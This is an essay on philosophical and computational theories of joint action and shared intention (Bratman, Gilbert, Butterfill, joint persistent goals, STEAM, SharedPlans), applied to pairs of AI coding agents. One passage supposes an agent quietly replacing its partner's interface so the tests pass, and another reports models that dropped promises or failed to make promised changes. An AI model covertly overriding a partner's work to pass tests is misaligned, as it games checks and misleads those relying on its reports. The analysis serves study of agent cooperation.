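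Bratman replies that Gold and Sugden confuse intending with believing. The second player expects to end up with nothing but does not intend to. It would not look for ways to bring this about, and it would gladly keep half the resource if it could do so without a fight. The first player expects its rival's intention to be effective but need not intend it to be. If the rival fell asleep, the first player would be just as happy to take everything. The argument therefore fails at the first step for the second player, and the two intentions do not interlock.

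This reply works better than the others Bratman could give. Readiness to help is a poor test if applied to only one player, because a hawk might gladly help a dove to back down, though the dove does not want to help the hawk. Bratman also requires each partner to make the success of the other's intention one of its own ends. This excludes the dove, who would like the hawk's demand to fail. But the requirement is so close to an ordinary description of cooperation that Gold and Sugden can fairly ask for an analysis of it.

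Bratman's earlier work also distinguishes shared cooperative activity from "pre-packaged cooperation", in which people fix their roles in advance and then carry them out without interacting. Even if they planned together, carrying out the plan is not a shared cooperative activity. A single round of Hawk–Dove or Hi-Lo allows no interaction, so neither is a shared cooperative activity in Bratman's sense, even if the Hi-Lo players are perfect team reasoners. The distinction does not address players who meet repeatedly and adjust to each other. Bratman illustrates the responsiveness that pre-packaged cooperation lacks with two singers adapting to each other in a duet, but Gold and Sugden object that this appeals to an intuition without explaining how responsiveness works.

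Suppose, though, that both players did intend the unequal outcome. They might be neighbours who want above all to avoid a fight, so they accept the rule "whoever is in the first position takes it" and remind each other of it. They would then come much closer to meeting Bratman's conditions, but it would also be natural to say that they were keeping the peace together. The counterexample is convincing only if the players lack the intentions that Bratman requires.

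The rivals and the neighbours could have the same payoff table. It shows how good each outcome is for each player, but not which outcomes a player intends and which it merely foresees. That difference would appear if something unexpected happened, such as the second player finding a safe way to keep half.

### Exploiting a partner's intention

In *Planning for Collective Agency*, Butterfill (2016) describes a harder case for Bratman. Ayesha and Beatrice are each handcuffed to the steering wheel of a moving car, and neither is strong enough to steer it alone. Ayesha wants them both to die and plans to force Beatrice at gunpoint to help drive over a cliff. A jolt throws the gun out of reach. Ayesha then realises that Beatrice, whose thoughts mirror her own, also intends that they drive over the cliff. She no longer needs the gun, so she now intends that they do it by way of both their intentions.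 Beatrice reasons in the same way, and all this is common knowledge.

Butterfill contrasts Ayesha and Beatrice with the friends in the film *Thelma and Louise*, who decide to drive off a cliff together. Ayesha and Beatrice appear to meet Bratman's conditions, yet each sees the other's intention only as an opportunity to exploit. They even seem to meet the conditions that Butterfill leaves aside. Ayesha would help if Beatrice's hand slipped, because she needs Beatrice's strength. If Beatrice changed her mind, Ayesha would have to give up too.

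Butterfill does not consider the case decisive, since one could insist that the two women do act jointly. Bratman could also reply that Ayesha treats the success of Beatrice's intention as a means, whereas a true partner adopts it as an end. One could test this by putting the gun back within Ayesha's reach. If she would pick it up as soon as Beatrice hesitated, she was never committed to acting through Beatrice's intention. But Bratman's reply would rely on the requirement that Gold and Sugden found unexplained.

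Butterfill's own proposal is parallel planning, in which each person plans both people's actions. Two people carrying a table through a narrow doorway could each work out how the two of them should move it, instead of planning only their own part and adjusting it to the other's plan. On Butterfill's account, they act jointly if each intends that they move the table, each pursues this by planning for both, and their plans match predictably and not by accident. Forcing one's partner at gunpoint to follow the plan would then be almost as irrational as forcing oneself at gunpoint.

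The difficulty is that people cannot normally intend someone else's actions. Butterfill answers that some planning takes place below the level of intention, in the processes that control bodily movement. These processes represent other people's actions as well as one's own, and some evidence suggests that people acting together sometimes represent the whole action at once. This may explain how people carry a table together, but it is less clear how it would extend to a project that lasts for weeks.

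### Does "we" already mean joint action?

Bratman's first condition is that I intend that *we walk together*. If "walk together" already means a joint action, the account is circular.

Bratman avoids this by using the words in a neutral sense. In this sense, you and the stranger also walk together, since you walk side by side without colliding, and two people "travel together" to Boston if they happen to be on the same plane. The other conditions then turn this neutral activity into a joint one. "We" can be neutral too, meaning simply you and me, or everyone in this part of the park. Butterfill gives another example, in which commuters crowd into a lift and together break it with their combined weight, though nobody would call this joint action.

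Some activities have no obvious neutral version. For example, two people who talk at the same time in the same room are not necessarily having a conversation. Bratman follows Christopher Kutz in suggesting that people could first acquire the idea of acting jointly from simple cases and then use it in intentions about more complex ones, which is plausible as long as the simple cases come first. The objection also matters less to a philosopher who only wants to show that joint action involves nothing beyond individuals and their attitudes, and who might therefore let the attitudes mention joint action without explaining the idea in simpler terms. For coding agents, it is easy to find a neutral description, such as "the program passes its tests with both our changes in it".

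### Less demanding accounts

Butterfill (2012), in *Joint Action and Development*, objects that Bratman's account can't explain an important kind of joint action in children. Some psychologists think children begin to act jointly at around their first birthday, and that this helps them learn about other minds. In one experiment, children pulled handles in turn to make a toy dog sing. But Bratman's conditions involve intentions about other people's intentions. If children need such intentions before they can act jointly, they already have much of the understanding that joint action was supposed to give them.

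Bratman replies, first, that the complex contents may be implicit. A person may consciously think only "we're doing this together" but feel something like "oh darn it!" when they let the other down. Second, the conditions are only sufficient, so children might share intentions by some simpler mechanism. Butterfill anticipates the second reply by considering what shared intentions are for. Old friends can coordinate their lunch plans through habit alone, but coordinating plans with an unfamiliar partner on a new task generally requires the ability to form intentions about that partner's intentions. Since young children do act jointly with unfamiliar partners, Butterfill concludes that there must be another kind of joint action, based on shared goals rather than shared intentions. Shared goals consist of a simpler pattern of goals and expectations. *Shared Goals and Development* (2015) uses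 a counterexample to argue that this pattern cannot do all that Butterfill wants.

Blomberg (2021), in *Intentional cooperation and acting as part of a single body*, considers whether partners could instead think of themselves as parts of one larger whole. To explain cooperation, this must rule out brute coercion, in which one person physically forces another to contribute. If I handcuff you to a broken oven door so that your weight keeps it shut, we aren't cooperating on dinner, even if you also intend that we cook it. Blomberg argues that thinking of ourselves as parts of a single *agent* still allows such coercion, because I could rationally use force on you for the sake of that agent's goal. On his account, coercion is ruled out when we each act as if to achieve the goal of a properly functioning single *body*, which requires no intentions about intentions.

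Blomberg also allows that some joint actions include a little coercion. Suppose the oven door breaks while we are cooking and I shove you against it to keep the heat in. You protest, but later you are glad I saved the meal. We were arguably still cooking together, though not fully cooperatively. *Cooperation* likewise argues for studying cooperation and shared intention to some extent separately.

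Elisabeth Pacherie's "lite" account of shared intention, in *Intentional joint agency*, builds on team reasoning. Two people share an intention if each sees themselves as a member of the team and expects the other to do the same, works out that a certain action is best for the team, and therefore intends to do their part. This requires less thought about other minds, though each person must still have a belief about how the other sees themselves. It also leaves out most of what Bratman says about filling in and revising a plan.

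### What could serve as an AI agent's intention

The worry about excessive demands applies differently to language models. They can readily produce sentences about what another agent intends, but it is less obvious that they have lasting intentions of their own.

An AI agent's intention might be a written plan. A coding agent, for example, might save a file that says "customer records will be a dictionary". But like a note in a diary, the file is not an intention if the agent never acts on it. The intention might instead be a goal in the model's context, the text it receives as input at each step. Such a goal can affect every action, but so can the rest of the text, and the goal may drop out during a long task. A disposition to keep to a plan comes closer to what Bratman describes, although the agent still needs a way to recover the plan.

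The most plausible candidate combines these. The agent would have a record of the plan and a stable tendency to look for ways to carry it out, reject options that conflict with it, and avoid reconsidering it unless something changes. Part of the agent's intention would then be outside the model. This is unusual but not absurd. Butterfill and Sinigaglia hold that even an action's *goal* can depend on the agent's surroundings, as long as something coordinates the action in a way that would normally bring the outcome about. A shared design file might therefore help give two agents' actions a common goal even if neither agent had an intention.

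Philosophers disagree about whether language models can have intentions. *Acting with AI* denies that current systems can form we-intentions. Someone who shares Donald Davidson's view of intentional action could add that intentions require a rich web of beliefs, desires and concepts. Bratman, by contrast, identifies intentions by their functions and the norms that govern them. If an agent reliably looked for means to its ends, rejected conflicting options and stuck to its plans, a sceptic would have to say which part of an intention was missing. Requiring rich concepts might also exclude the young children whose joint actions Butterfill and Pacherie want to explain.

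In episode 26 of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, the philosopher Iwan Williams discusses whether language models contain representations that resemble intentions rather than beliefs. He considers planning and directive function. A representation has a directive function, roughly, if it helps to bring something about rather than describing it. Describing and bringing about are hard to separate in a language model because it generates text by predicting it. An internal state that represents "dictionary" as the next word both predicts the word and helps to produce it.

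Researchers could use Bratman's contrast between intending and believing to test whether an agent has an intention. Suppose Agent A has settled on a dictionary and then finds a convenient tool that works only with lists. If A merely predicted that it would use a dictionary, it could take the tool and update its prediction. If A intended to use one, it should pass over the tool or openly reconsider the plan. Researchers could also block A's usual way of building a dictionary and see whether it looks for another. These tests would be more informative than asking A what it intends, since a model can write "I intend to use a dictionary" whether or not the sentence affects what it does later.

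### The two versions of the repository case

If both coding agents can have intentions in this functional sense, Bratman's conditions partly distinguish the two versions of the repository case.

| Bratman's requirement | Version 1: separate tickets | Version 2: agreed design |
|---|---|---|
| Each intends that the two deliver a working program | No, each aims to finish its own ticket | Yes, if each treats the design as settled |
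| Each intends this to happen through the other's intention | No | Unclear |
| Each intends that their detailed plans fit together | No, each only adapts its own work | Yes |
| Each is ready to help | No | Yes |
| Each keeps its intention only if the other does | No | Unclear |
| Each responds to the other for the sake of the whole program | No, only for the sake of its own ticket | Yes |
| All this is common knowledge | No, as there is no shared intention to know about | Yes, if both know what they have agreed |

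The unclear entry about the other's intention matters most. Suppose A can edit B's files and realises it could finish sooner by quietly replacing B's interface with its own. The tests would pass, and both agents would score 1. If A intends only that the program work, it has no reason not to do this, just as a gangster who only wants company on a walk has no reason not to force someone along at gunpoint. If A also intends the program to come about through B's intention, it would ask B first or offer help that fits B's plan. A developer could not tell from the payoffs which intention A has, but could test for it by giving A access to B's files and watching what it does.

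Version 2 also depends on the agents continuing to exchange messages. If they agreed on every detail and then coded without communicating, Bratman would count the design stage as shared cooperative activity and the coding as pre-packaged. When A finds that a list is too slow and tells B about the change, the coding itself involves mutual responsiveness.

In the experiments by Mediratta and colleagues, some pairs of agents agreed on a correct joint design, but each agent then left the merging to the other. If each agent intended that the pair deliver the combined program, it had a reason to make sure that somebody merged the code, since merging was a means to that end. The agents may have intended only to complete their own halves, or they may have intended to deliver the whole program and wrongly trusted each other to finish it. A developer could investigate by telling one agent, before the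 deadline, that nobody has merged the code. An agent that intends to deliver the whole program should then merge the code or arrange for its partner to do so, even if its own half is complete.

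## Joint commitment in philosophy and in software agents

Suppose Agent B agrees to merge the pair's work but then starts on something else. On Bratman's theory, B has dropped an intention or failed to carry it out. Many people would add that B has let Agent A down, and that A is entitled to complain in a way that an uninvolved agent is not. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that having such claims on one another is the core of acting together.

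### What walking partners owe each other

In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) describes José and Marta walking to the bank. If José suddenly stops, Marta is in a position to demand that he walk on and to rebuke him for stopping. It is not obvious that a bystander could do either. Gilbert calls this position standing, and treats "Marta has the standing to demand it" as equivalent to "José owes it to Marta" and "Marta has a right to it". Even with this standing, Marta might do better to ask José whether something is wrong than to demand that he walk on.

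José also can't properly end the walk just by announcing that he is going home. He needs Marta's agreement, unless they understood from the start that either could leave. Patty and Fred meet on Fifth Avenue and walk together on the understanding that they will continue only as long as it suits them both, so Patty can say "I'm stopping here" without wronging Fred.

Gilbert explains both points in terms of joint commitment. Two people form a joint commitment when each openly expresses readiness to be committed with the other, and this is common knowledge between them. For example, Marta and José form one if she suggests walking to the bank and he nods. People can also express readiness to let some procedure commit them, such as having one member make the decisions.

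In a joint commitment, the parties commit to endorse a goal "as a body", meaning that their actions together should resemble those of a single person with that goal. If two people are giving a room one coat of paint and one has finished a wall, the other should not paint it again. Gilbert defines people as acting together if and only if each acts to promote a goal in light of their joint commitment to it.

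A person can reverse a decision they made alone, but Marta and José made their commitment together, so both must take part in ending it. This also explains why each has the standing to rebuke the other. Marta helped to settle what José ought to do, so when she tells him to walk on, she is demanding something that is in a sense hers. This "ought", which is not a moral one, means that José's passing inclinations are not a good enough reason to stop, though something more serious might be.

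The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections to this account of joint commitment. Expressing readiness to each other may already be a joint action, which would make the account circular. People may also all be ready to do something without anyone committing to it. And some philosophers think that partners are free to withdraw without each other's permission. The circularity is less of a problem for software, because a developer can decide in advance which messages count as expressing readiness.

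### Agreements made under threat

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gilbert holds that partners have obligations to each other even when one has coerced the other. On this view, a robber who forces a passer-by at gunpoint to agree to help carry a stolen safe would have the standing to rebuke her for putting down her end, which is hard to believe.

Bratman makes a similar objection with a pillager and a lazy plunderer who raid a village together. Bratman argues that because the raid is so wrong, the pillager has no claim on the plunderer's help, so people can act together without obligations. Gilbert replies that these obligations are of a special kind. The pillager can have the standing to demand a more thorough search even though it would be morally wrong for him to make the demand and for the plunderer to obey it.

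This reply works better for the plunderer than for the passer-by. A lazy member of a willing gang does seem to let the others down. But Gilbert says standing comes from the parties deciding together what each should do, and the robber decided everything alone. Gilbert could insist that agreeing under threat is still agreeing, but then people need to do very little to make a joint commitment.

### Promises and reliance

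On the rival view, the obligations come from ordinary moral principles that usually apply when people act together. Bratman has used a principle from T. M. Scanlon's work on promising, roughly that people should live up to expectations they have deliberately created. If José leads Marta to expect his company and she sets out because of it, he owes it to her to come. Facundo Alonso also connects these obligations with the partners' reliance on each other. A promise would explain why only Marta can release José, since only the person who receives a promise can release the other from it. On this view, the robber and the pillager have no claim, because no plausible moral principle protects their expectations.

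Bratman (2022), in *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, accepts that such obligations often help to sustain a shared intention, but denies that they are part of what acting together is. The disagreement is clearest when both walkers are insincere. Suppose Marta and José agree to walk to the bank, but Marta plans to start a quarrel halfway there and José plans to complain about his knee. For Gilbert, reaching the bank is still their collective goal because of that agreement. Bratman points out that neither intends to get there, and that their actual intentions would explain why the walk breaks down.

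Gilbert thinks that a collective goal can motivate people who have no matching personal goal. On her view, "We are storming the Bastille" is enough to explain why someone is rushing forward. An insincere walker might therefore still reach the bank because he feels he owes it to the other walker. But a commitment that the walkers ignore doesn't explain where they go. If two coding agents have both written "I will keep to the design" but neither tends to do so, a developer should expect their code to clash. Bratman's account is better for predicting what agents will do, while Gilbert's explains why A's complaint differs from a bystander's.

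Experiments have not settled whether ordinary people share Gilbert's intuitions. *Intuitions about Joint Commitment* tested people's reactions to controlled scenarios and found hints of a link between commitment and joint action, but no evidence that commitment is essential to joint action. Other experiments have supported her view.

### The joint persistent goal

Computer scientists came to joint commitment through the practical problem of what an agent should do when it learns something its partner does not know. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts a convoy with ordinary traffic, in which drivers coordinate through signs and rules without being a team.

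*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) argues that a convoy needs more than two drivers who each intend to do their part as long as the other does, and who both know this. In its example, one driver leads until the other knows the way home. Nothing in these intentions stops the leader from speeding off after realising that they don't know the way, or the follower from pulling over to enjoy the scenery after recognising the neighbourhood. The convoy can break up even if neither happens. If the follower pulls over with engine trouble, the leader may take this to mean "I know my way now" and drive on. A follower who foresees this may be afraid to pull over at all.

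A single agent is committed to a goal, or has a "persistent goal", if it believes the goal is not yet achieved, wants to achieve it, and goes on wanting this until it believes that the goal is achieved or impossible, or that the reason for it has gone. A team's commitment can't be defined just by replacing "believes" with "mutually believe" throughout, because one member may privately discover that the goal is impossible. (Mutual belief has the same layers as common knowledge, but the belief may be false.) That member has to give the goal up, so the team no longer has a mutual goal, even though the definition requires it to keep one until everybody knows that the goal is impossible.

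Levesque and colleagues therefore weaken what members may assume about each other. Let p be the goal and q the reason for pursuing it. Two agents have a joint persistent goal to achieve p if:

1. They mutually believe that p is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that each of them wants p to become true.
3. They mutually believe that each has p as a *weak goal*, and they go on believing this until they mutually believe that p is true, that p can never be true, or that q no longer holds.

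An agent has p as a weak goal if one of these is the case:

- It does not believe that p is true, and it wants p to become true.
- It believes that p is true, and it wants to make this mutually believed.
- It believes that p can never be true, and it wants to make this mutually believed.

An agent that privately learns that the goal is achieved or impossible may therefore stop pursuing it, but must then try to tell its partner. The failed convoy lacked this duty to report. Under such a duty, a follower who recognises the neighbourhood has to signal before turning off, and a leader who has seen no signal can assume that the follower still needs leading.

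The 1990 definition does not cover the case where an agent privately learns that q no longer holds, perhaps because the customer has cancelled the order. The agent has to go on wanting p and does not have to tell its partner what it has learned. Smith and Cohen (1996), in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*, use a version with a fourth case, in which the agent believes that q no longer holds and wants to make this mutually believed.

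Under the definition, an agent cannot give up a goal merely because it suspects that its partner has. Levesque and colleagues defend this persistence by arguing that the agent can count on its partner to tell it if the goal becomes hopeless, and that a team whose members quit at the first doubt would break up. An agent commits to its own part only as part of the joint action, so it may refuse to lift its end of the piano if its partner can't lift the other. If its partner is struggling, it may redo its own part to make the joint action succeed.

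### The duty to report in the repository case

Suppose both coding agents want the whole program to pass its tests, and each knows the other does. A discovers that an outside service the program depends on has shut down permanently, so the tests can never pass. If the agents only share a goal, A can drop it and take another ticket while B keeps working for six hours. If they have a joint persistent goal, A has to tell B that the tests can't pass.

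Both agents score 0 in either case, so the payoff table from the first section cannot show the difference. One could fix this by subtracting points from both scores for every hour of wasted work. A would then have a reason to send the message, as long as sending it lowered A's score by less than the wasted work would.

The choice between a list and a dictionary is less straightforward. If the agents' only joint goal is for the program to pass its tests, the duty to report does not apply to A's discovery that a list is too slow, because the discovery does not mean that the goal is achieved, impossible or pointless. A might still tell B about it, to help the program pass. The duty does apply if the agents also have a joint goal to build the program with lists. A team therefore needs joint commitments to the steps of its plan as well as to the final result.

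Mutual belief is also hard to achieve when messages can get lost. Agent A cannot be sure that agent B has read its message until B replies, B cannot be sure that its reply arrived until A replies, and so on without end. Levesque and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that agents can always reach mutual belief, and suggest an expiry date as one way out. Suspicion can also prevent mutual belief. If one party to a treaty doubts the other, or believes that the other doubts it, they do not mutually believe that they share the goal, and so have no joint commitment.

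The definition partly resembles Gilbert's account. Smith and Cohen prove that if the agents are sincere, a request followed by a confirmation creates a joint persistent goal. This exchange is close to Gilbert's open expression of readiness. The reason q can also represent the understanding between Patty and Fred. If q is "we both still want to walk", Patty may leave whenever she likes, but not without telling Fred.

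But under this definition, neither agent owes the other anything. The duty to report is just another of each agent's goals. Strictly speaking, an agent cannot break a joint persistent goal, because if A quietly gives up and never tries to tell B, the third condition did not hold and the two never had one. José, by contrast, can violate a joint commitment and still be subject to it while Marta rebukes him.

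### STEAM

In the mid-1990s, Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California was working on simulated helicopter pilots for a military training simulator. Each pilot was a separate program, and up to eight flew together as a company. At first, programmers wrote the coordination instructions by hand, such as one for a scout to tell the others when it had finished scouting.

As the missions grew more complex, the pilots began to fail in unforeseen ways. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) lists nine examples. A commander abandoned its company in battle and flew home alone. A scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report. On another occasion, only the scout reached the holding area, and after scouting ahead it waited for a company that no longer existed. One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling the others, so the company planned an unnecessary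 detour around it.

The programmers could add an instruction after each failure, but this did not prevent the next failure. Tambe's alternative was STEAM, a set of 283 general rules for teamwork based on joint persistent goals. The leader announces a team activity and repeats the announcement if the others do not answer in time. Nobody starts until everyone has confirmed. A pilot that learns the activity is finished, impossible or irrelevant must tell the others before ending it. For instance, if it sees a tank on the route, it tells the company to abandon the flight plan and gives the tank's position, instead of taking evasive action alone.

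Tambe also required a joint commitment to each step that the whole team carries out, because members who agree only on the final goal may follow plans that cancel each other out. This requirement parallels the SharedPlans formalism. To handle the loss of a member, STEAM records whether an activity needs every role or only one of several, so the pilots can work out whether a crash makes the activity impossible. If it does, a pilot that can take over the missing role volunteers to do so, unless the team already depends on it in its current role.

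Reporting everything would be expensive, and in a hostile area radio messages are also a risk. A pilot therefore compares the cost of a message with the expected cost of silence. Let τ be the probability that its teammates don't already know the fact, M the cost to the team if they act without knowing it, and C the cost of the message. The pilot sends the message only if

τ × M > C

Suppose a message costs 1. In clear weather, everyone can probably see that the company has reached a landmark, so τ might be 0.1. If a misunderstanding would cost only 2, silence has an expected cost of 0.2, and the pilot says nothing. The others can probably see a tank just as well, but if a misunderstanding would cost 50, the expected cost of silence is 5 and the pilot reports it. (These numbers are only an illustration. STEAM itself used "low", "medium" and "high".)

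Tambe argues that this is compatible with the theory, which requires agents to seek mutual belief rather than to send messages. But a pilot that keeps quiet about the landmark accepts a one-in-ten chance that a teammate does not know. STEAM therefore turns the duty to report into a calculation of payoffs. The joint commitment still determines which facts a pilot should consider reporting, and it gives the pilot a reason to count the team's losses as well as its own.

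Tambe reports that STEAM dealt with all nine failures, though sometimes the company could only recognise that its mission had failed and fly home. Teams using STEAM took part in about ten large exercises, and expert human pilots evaluated them favourably. In other tasks, simulated pilots transporting troops reused all 283 of STEAM's rules, and simulated football players reused 110.

Tambe then compared STEAM with a cautious team that always communicated and a reckless team that communicated only when silence would be very harmful. The cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as STEAM, and in the attack missions it could not run in real time with more than six pilots. In ordinary conditions, the reckless team got stuck on its way to the battle. In the transport missions it managed with one or two messages, but not when Tambe made the transports arrive late.

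These comparisons support the rule about communication overhead more than they support joint commitment. The evidence for joint commitment is that the new pilots avoided recurring failures of the hand-written version, but the system's own developer listed the repaired failures and gave no measured failure rate. STEAM also avoided the hard problem of disagreement because the other pilots accepted the leader's choice.

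### Commitments in recent agent frameworks

*GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for language-model agents that builds explicitly on joint intentions and STEAM. The agents work in pairs in the video game Minecraft. One agent proposes what each of them will do next. For example, it might offer to hand over planks if its partner will turn them into a crafting table and put the table in a chest. If the two agents' plans fit together, the software records that the first agent owes the planks, and that the partner owes the table once it has received them. The software then inspects the agents' inventories and the chest, which replaces much of the reporting that STEAM required of agents. It also checks separately whether the original task succeeded, because two agents can both do what they agreed to do and still fail if they divided the work wrongly.

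*AECP* (2026) describes a protocol for coding agents that compares the code each agent delivers with its recorded commitments. The protocol responds partly to a problem in *CooperBench* (2026), where agents did not make changes they had promised, while their partners assumed they had. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) describes plans as a form of joint commitment but points out that writing a goal down does not keep it up to date or ensure that everyone reads it the same way.

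Recent systems have therefore revived the idea of tracking agents' obligations to one another. STEAM's more general rule, that agents report whenever a team activity is finished, impossible or irrelevant, is harder to find. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (2026) notes that two classic tools, the Contract Net protocol for bidding on tasks and the message language FIPA-ACL, do not monitor or compare agents' intentions while work is under way. It proposes a software layer that would do both.

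Unlike Tambe's pilots, language-model agents may also cease to exist while they are party to an agreement. In an example from *Relic* (2026), two coding agents agree to rerun the tests and get a review before merging. If a third agent then replaces one of them, the agreement does not automatically carry over to the replacement. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents that promise to do something later, although they may no longer be running by then. Such a promise is defective from the start, even if it sounds sincere.

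### What could replace rebuke

If agent B breaks its promise to merge the code, agent A can write "You said you would do this". Among people, such a rebuke is a reminder, but it is also unpleasant, and the offender may lose a partner. An AI agent can respond to the reminder while the message is in its context, but if it keeps no memory between tasks, it will not learn from the rebuke.

Gilbert does not think that partners have to rebuke each other. *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency* imagines a designer who is considering creatures that make joint commitments, but who fears that constant demands and rebukes will make them unhappy. The answer is that the creatures need not issue any, because what matters is that they would have the standing to rebuke one another. Helping a slow partner keep up may work better, in which case they are obligated to help.

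Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested whether language models track one aspect of standing, the power to release someone from a promise. A model working as an assistant in a team chat promised one person, say Alice, to do something such as booking a room, and someone later cancelled the request. Only Alice, or someone she or the assistant's operator had authorised, could release the assistant. With no stated policy, Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs when a colleague without authority told them to. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B made the opposite mistake, carrying out the promise in 69% of runs after Alice had cancelled it, often after acknowledging the cancellation a few messages earlier.

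A one-paragraph policy led the two larger models to check with Alice, but the smaller model still lost track of the cancellation. Adding a ledger of promises helped with this, raising gpt-6-luna's rate of correct responses from 49% with the policy alone to 83%. These promises were to people, so the results may not carry over to promises between agents. They do suggest that a written rule and a reliable record can make up for much of what a model fails to track.

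A developer could also attach a penalty to breaking a promise, which would make a promise to hunt the stag credible in Aumann's stag hunt. If the penalty is greater than the 7 each hunter gets when both hunt hares, a hunter that has promised to hunt the stag does best by hunting it, whatever the other does. But the penalty should lapse if the other hunter agrees to call off the hunt. The payoffs then depend on who made the promise and who agreed to end it, as well as on which animals the hunters pursue.

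Penalties, ledgers, inspections and STEAM's rules for replacing a missing member can achieve much of what rebuke achieves in practice. Whether the agents still have a commitment depends on the theory. A joint persistent goal requires only that the agents keep to the goal and report what they learn, so nobody needs to hold them to account. Gilbert's joint commitment requires that the agents owe something to each other. If one company runs both agents and only the company minds whether the code works, it may be more accurate to say that each agent is committed to the company rather than to the other agent.

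An experimenter could test for the difference by having A tell B to finish the merge in some runs, and having an uninvolved agent of equal rank send the same message in others. The experimenter could also have each of them tell B not to bother. If B gives A's messages more weight than the outsider's, it is at least behaving like a party to a joint commitment. If B obeys whoever wrote last, A has no special standing with it, though a ledger may still make B reliable.

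## Shared plans compared with joint policies

STEAM's simulated pilots weighed the drawbacks of sending a radio message against those of staying silent, which suggests that a good enough payoff model might serve the same purpose as a commitment. The games in earlier sections are too simple to test this, because each player mostly chooses just once. AI researchers have a much richer model, in which agents act over many steps, see different things and can send each other messages. If that model also leaves out something about a shared plan, the omission can't be explained by the simplicity of the earlier games' payoff tables.

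### The common-reward decision process

The standard payoff model of a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) defines it by a set of agents and the parts below. The last column shows what each part is in the repository case.

| Part | Meaning | Repository case |
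|---|---|---|
| States | Everything that matters about the world at one moment | The files, and whether an outside service is running |
| Actions | What each agent can do at each step | Edit a file, run a test, send a message |
| Transition probabilities | How likely each next state is, given the current state and everyone's actions | How likely an edit is to fix a bug |
| Observations | What each agent sees, which the others may not | A's own test results, B's messages |
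| Common reward | One number per step, the same for every agent | 1 when the whole program passes its tests |
| Start and horizon | The probability of each starting state, and the number of steps | The old program, and the time until the deadline |

An agent's history is the sequence of everything it has observed and done so far. Its policy gives the probability of each action after each possible history, and a joint policy consists of one policy for each agent. The value of a joint policy is the total reward it can be expected to bring:

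J(π) = E[R₀ + R₁ + … + R_T]

Here π is the joint policy, R₀ is the reward at the first step and R_T the reward at the last. A solution is a joint policy with the highest possible value. Hi-Lo is the special case with one step and nothing to observe.

For example, suppose a customer needs records as lists with probability 0.7 and as dictionaries with probability 0.3, and only Agent A learns which. Both agents score 1 if both use the form the customer needs, and 0 otherwise. If they cannot communicate, they do best by always using lists, which gives an expected score of 0.7. Now suppose A can first show B a red or a green light. If A shows red for lists and green for dictionaries, and B follows this code, the joint policy gives a score of 1. The opposite code works equally well. But if A uses one code and B the other, B always picks the wrong form and both score 0.

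The problem has two perfect solutions, but the agents fail if each follows a different one. Developers usually avoid this mismatch by training the agents together, so that each learns its half of the same joint policy.

### SharedPlans

The computer scientists Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus developed SharedPlans, a formal account of what people or programs must believe and intend in order to collaborate. As Grosz and Hunsberger, in *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, summarise it, agents have a shared plan to do something if and only if:

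1. Each intends that the group do it.
2. They mutually believe in a recipe for doing it, which may be incomplete.
3. They have individual or group plans for the steps in the recipe.
4. They intend that whoever has taken on a step succeed in it.
5. If the plan is incomplete, they are committed to making the missing decisions as a group.

A recipe for an act is a set of smaller acts that, done under certain constraints, amount to doing the whole act. Two friends can have a shared plan to go to the cinema before they have chosen a film.

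The account uses two kinds of intention. An agent intends *to* perform its own actions, and intends *that* something be the case when it depends on others. Suppose the coding agents' recipe for the program is to write the database layer, write the interface and merge the two. A has taken on the first step and B the second. A intends *to* write the database layer and intends *that* B be able to write the interface. A therefore has a reason not to rename a table that B's code relies on, and to help if B gets stuck.

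Neither agent has taken on the third step yet, which some of Mediratta and colleagues' agents each left for the other to do. When a step in a shared plan has no owner, the fifth condition commits both agents to deciding who will do it.

Grosz and Hunsberger add two constraints on each member's intention that the group do the thing. First, the intention must have the same content for everyone. If one person intends that we cook dinner today at seven and another that we cook tomorrow at nine, they will not be cooking together. Second, members may change this intention only in line with a group decision, because otherwise their intentions would soon differ.

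The second constraint covers only some of an agent's decisions. Once the group has assigned B the interface, B alone decides how to write it. A can reorganise its own code without asking, but if the recipe specifies that records are lists, A can't switch to dictionaries by itself. This restriction is part of the recipe, whereas on the joint persistent goal account, A had to report that lists were too slow only if the agents had a separate joint goal of using them.

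This could slow the work, because if B is unavailable for six hours, A must either wait or carry on with a format that it knows is too slow. Grosz and Hunsberger leave open how a group makes its decisions, and mention unanimous consent and auctions as possibilities. The agents could also agree at the start that whoever owns a component may change its format after giving notice. A could then act at once, and the change would still follow a rule they had decided on together.

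### What a policy seems to leave out

Hakli and Mäkelä (2017), in *Planning in the We-mode*, argue that decision theory and game theory have no clear place for plans. Both theories represent beliefs as probabilities and desires as payoffs. They also include strategies, but Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that these theories can easily define a commitment to future action. Their argument applies to the Dec-POMDP in three ways.

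Plans are partial, whereas a policy specifies what to do after every possible history of observations. If an agent can observe any of ten things at each step, there are a million possible histories after six steps, and a policy needs an instruction for each. A planner can settle the outline now and leave the details until it knows more.

Agents with plans also tend not to reconsider them. Suppose the agents have agreed on dictionaries, and A then finds a tool that would make lists slightly better. If A has a plan, it would normally stick with dictionaries. In a Dec-POMDP, the earlier agreement is not in itself a reason for A to do so. It matters only if B's later actions depend on it, because A then does worse by ignoring it.

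Finally, a plan connects means to ends, which guides agents in repairing the plan and helping each other. If A knows that it is calling an outside service to convert currencies, it can look for another service when that one shuts down. A policy also has an action for this case if someone foresaw it, but it doesn't record what the original step was for.

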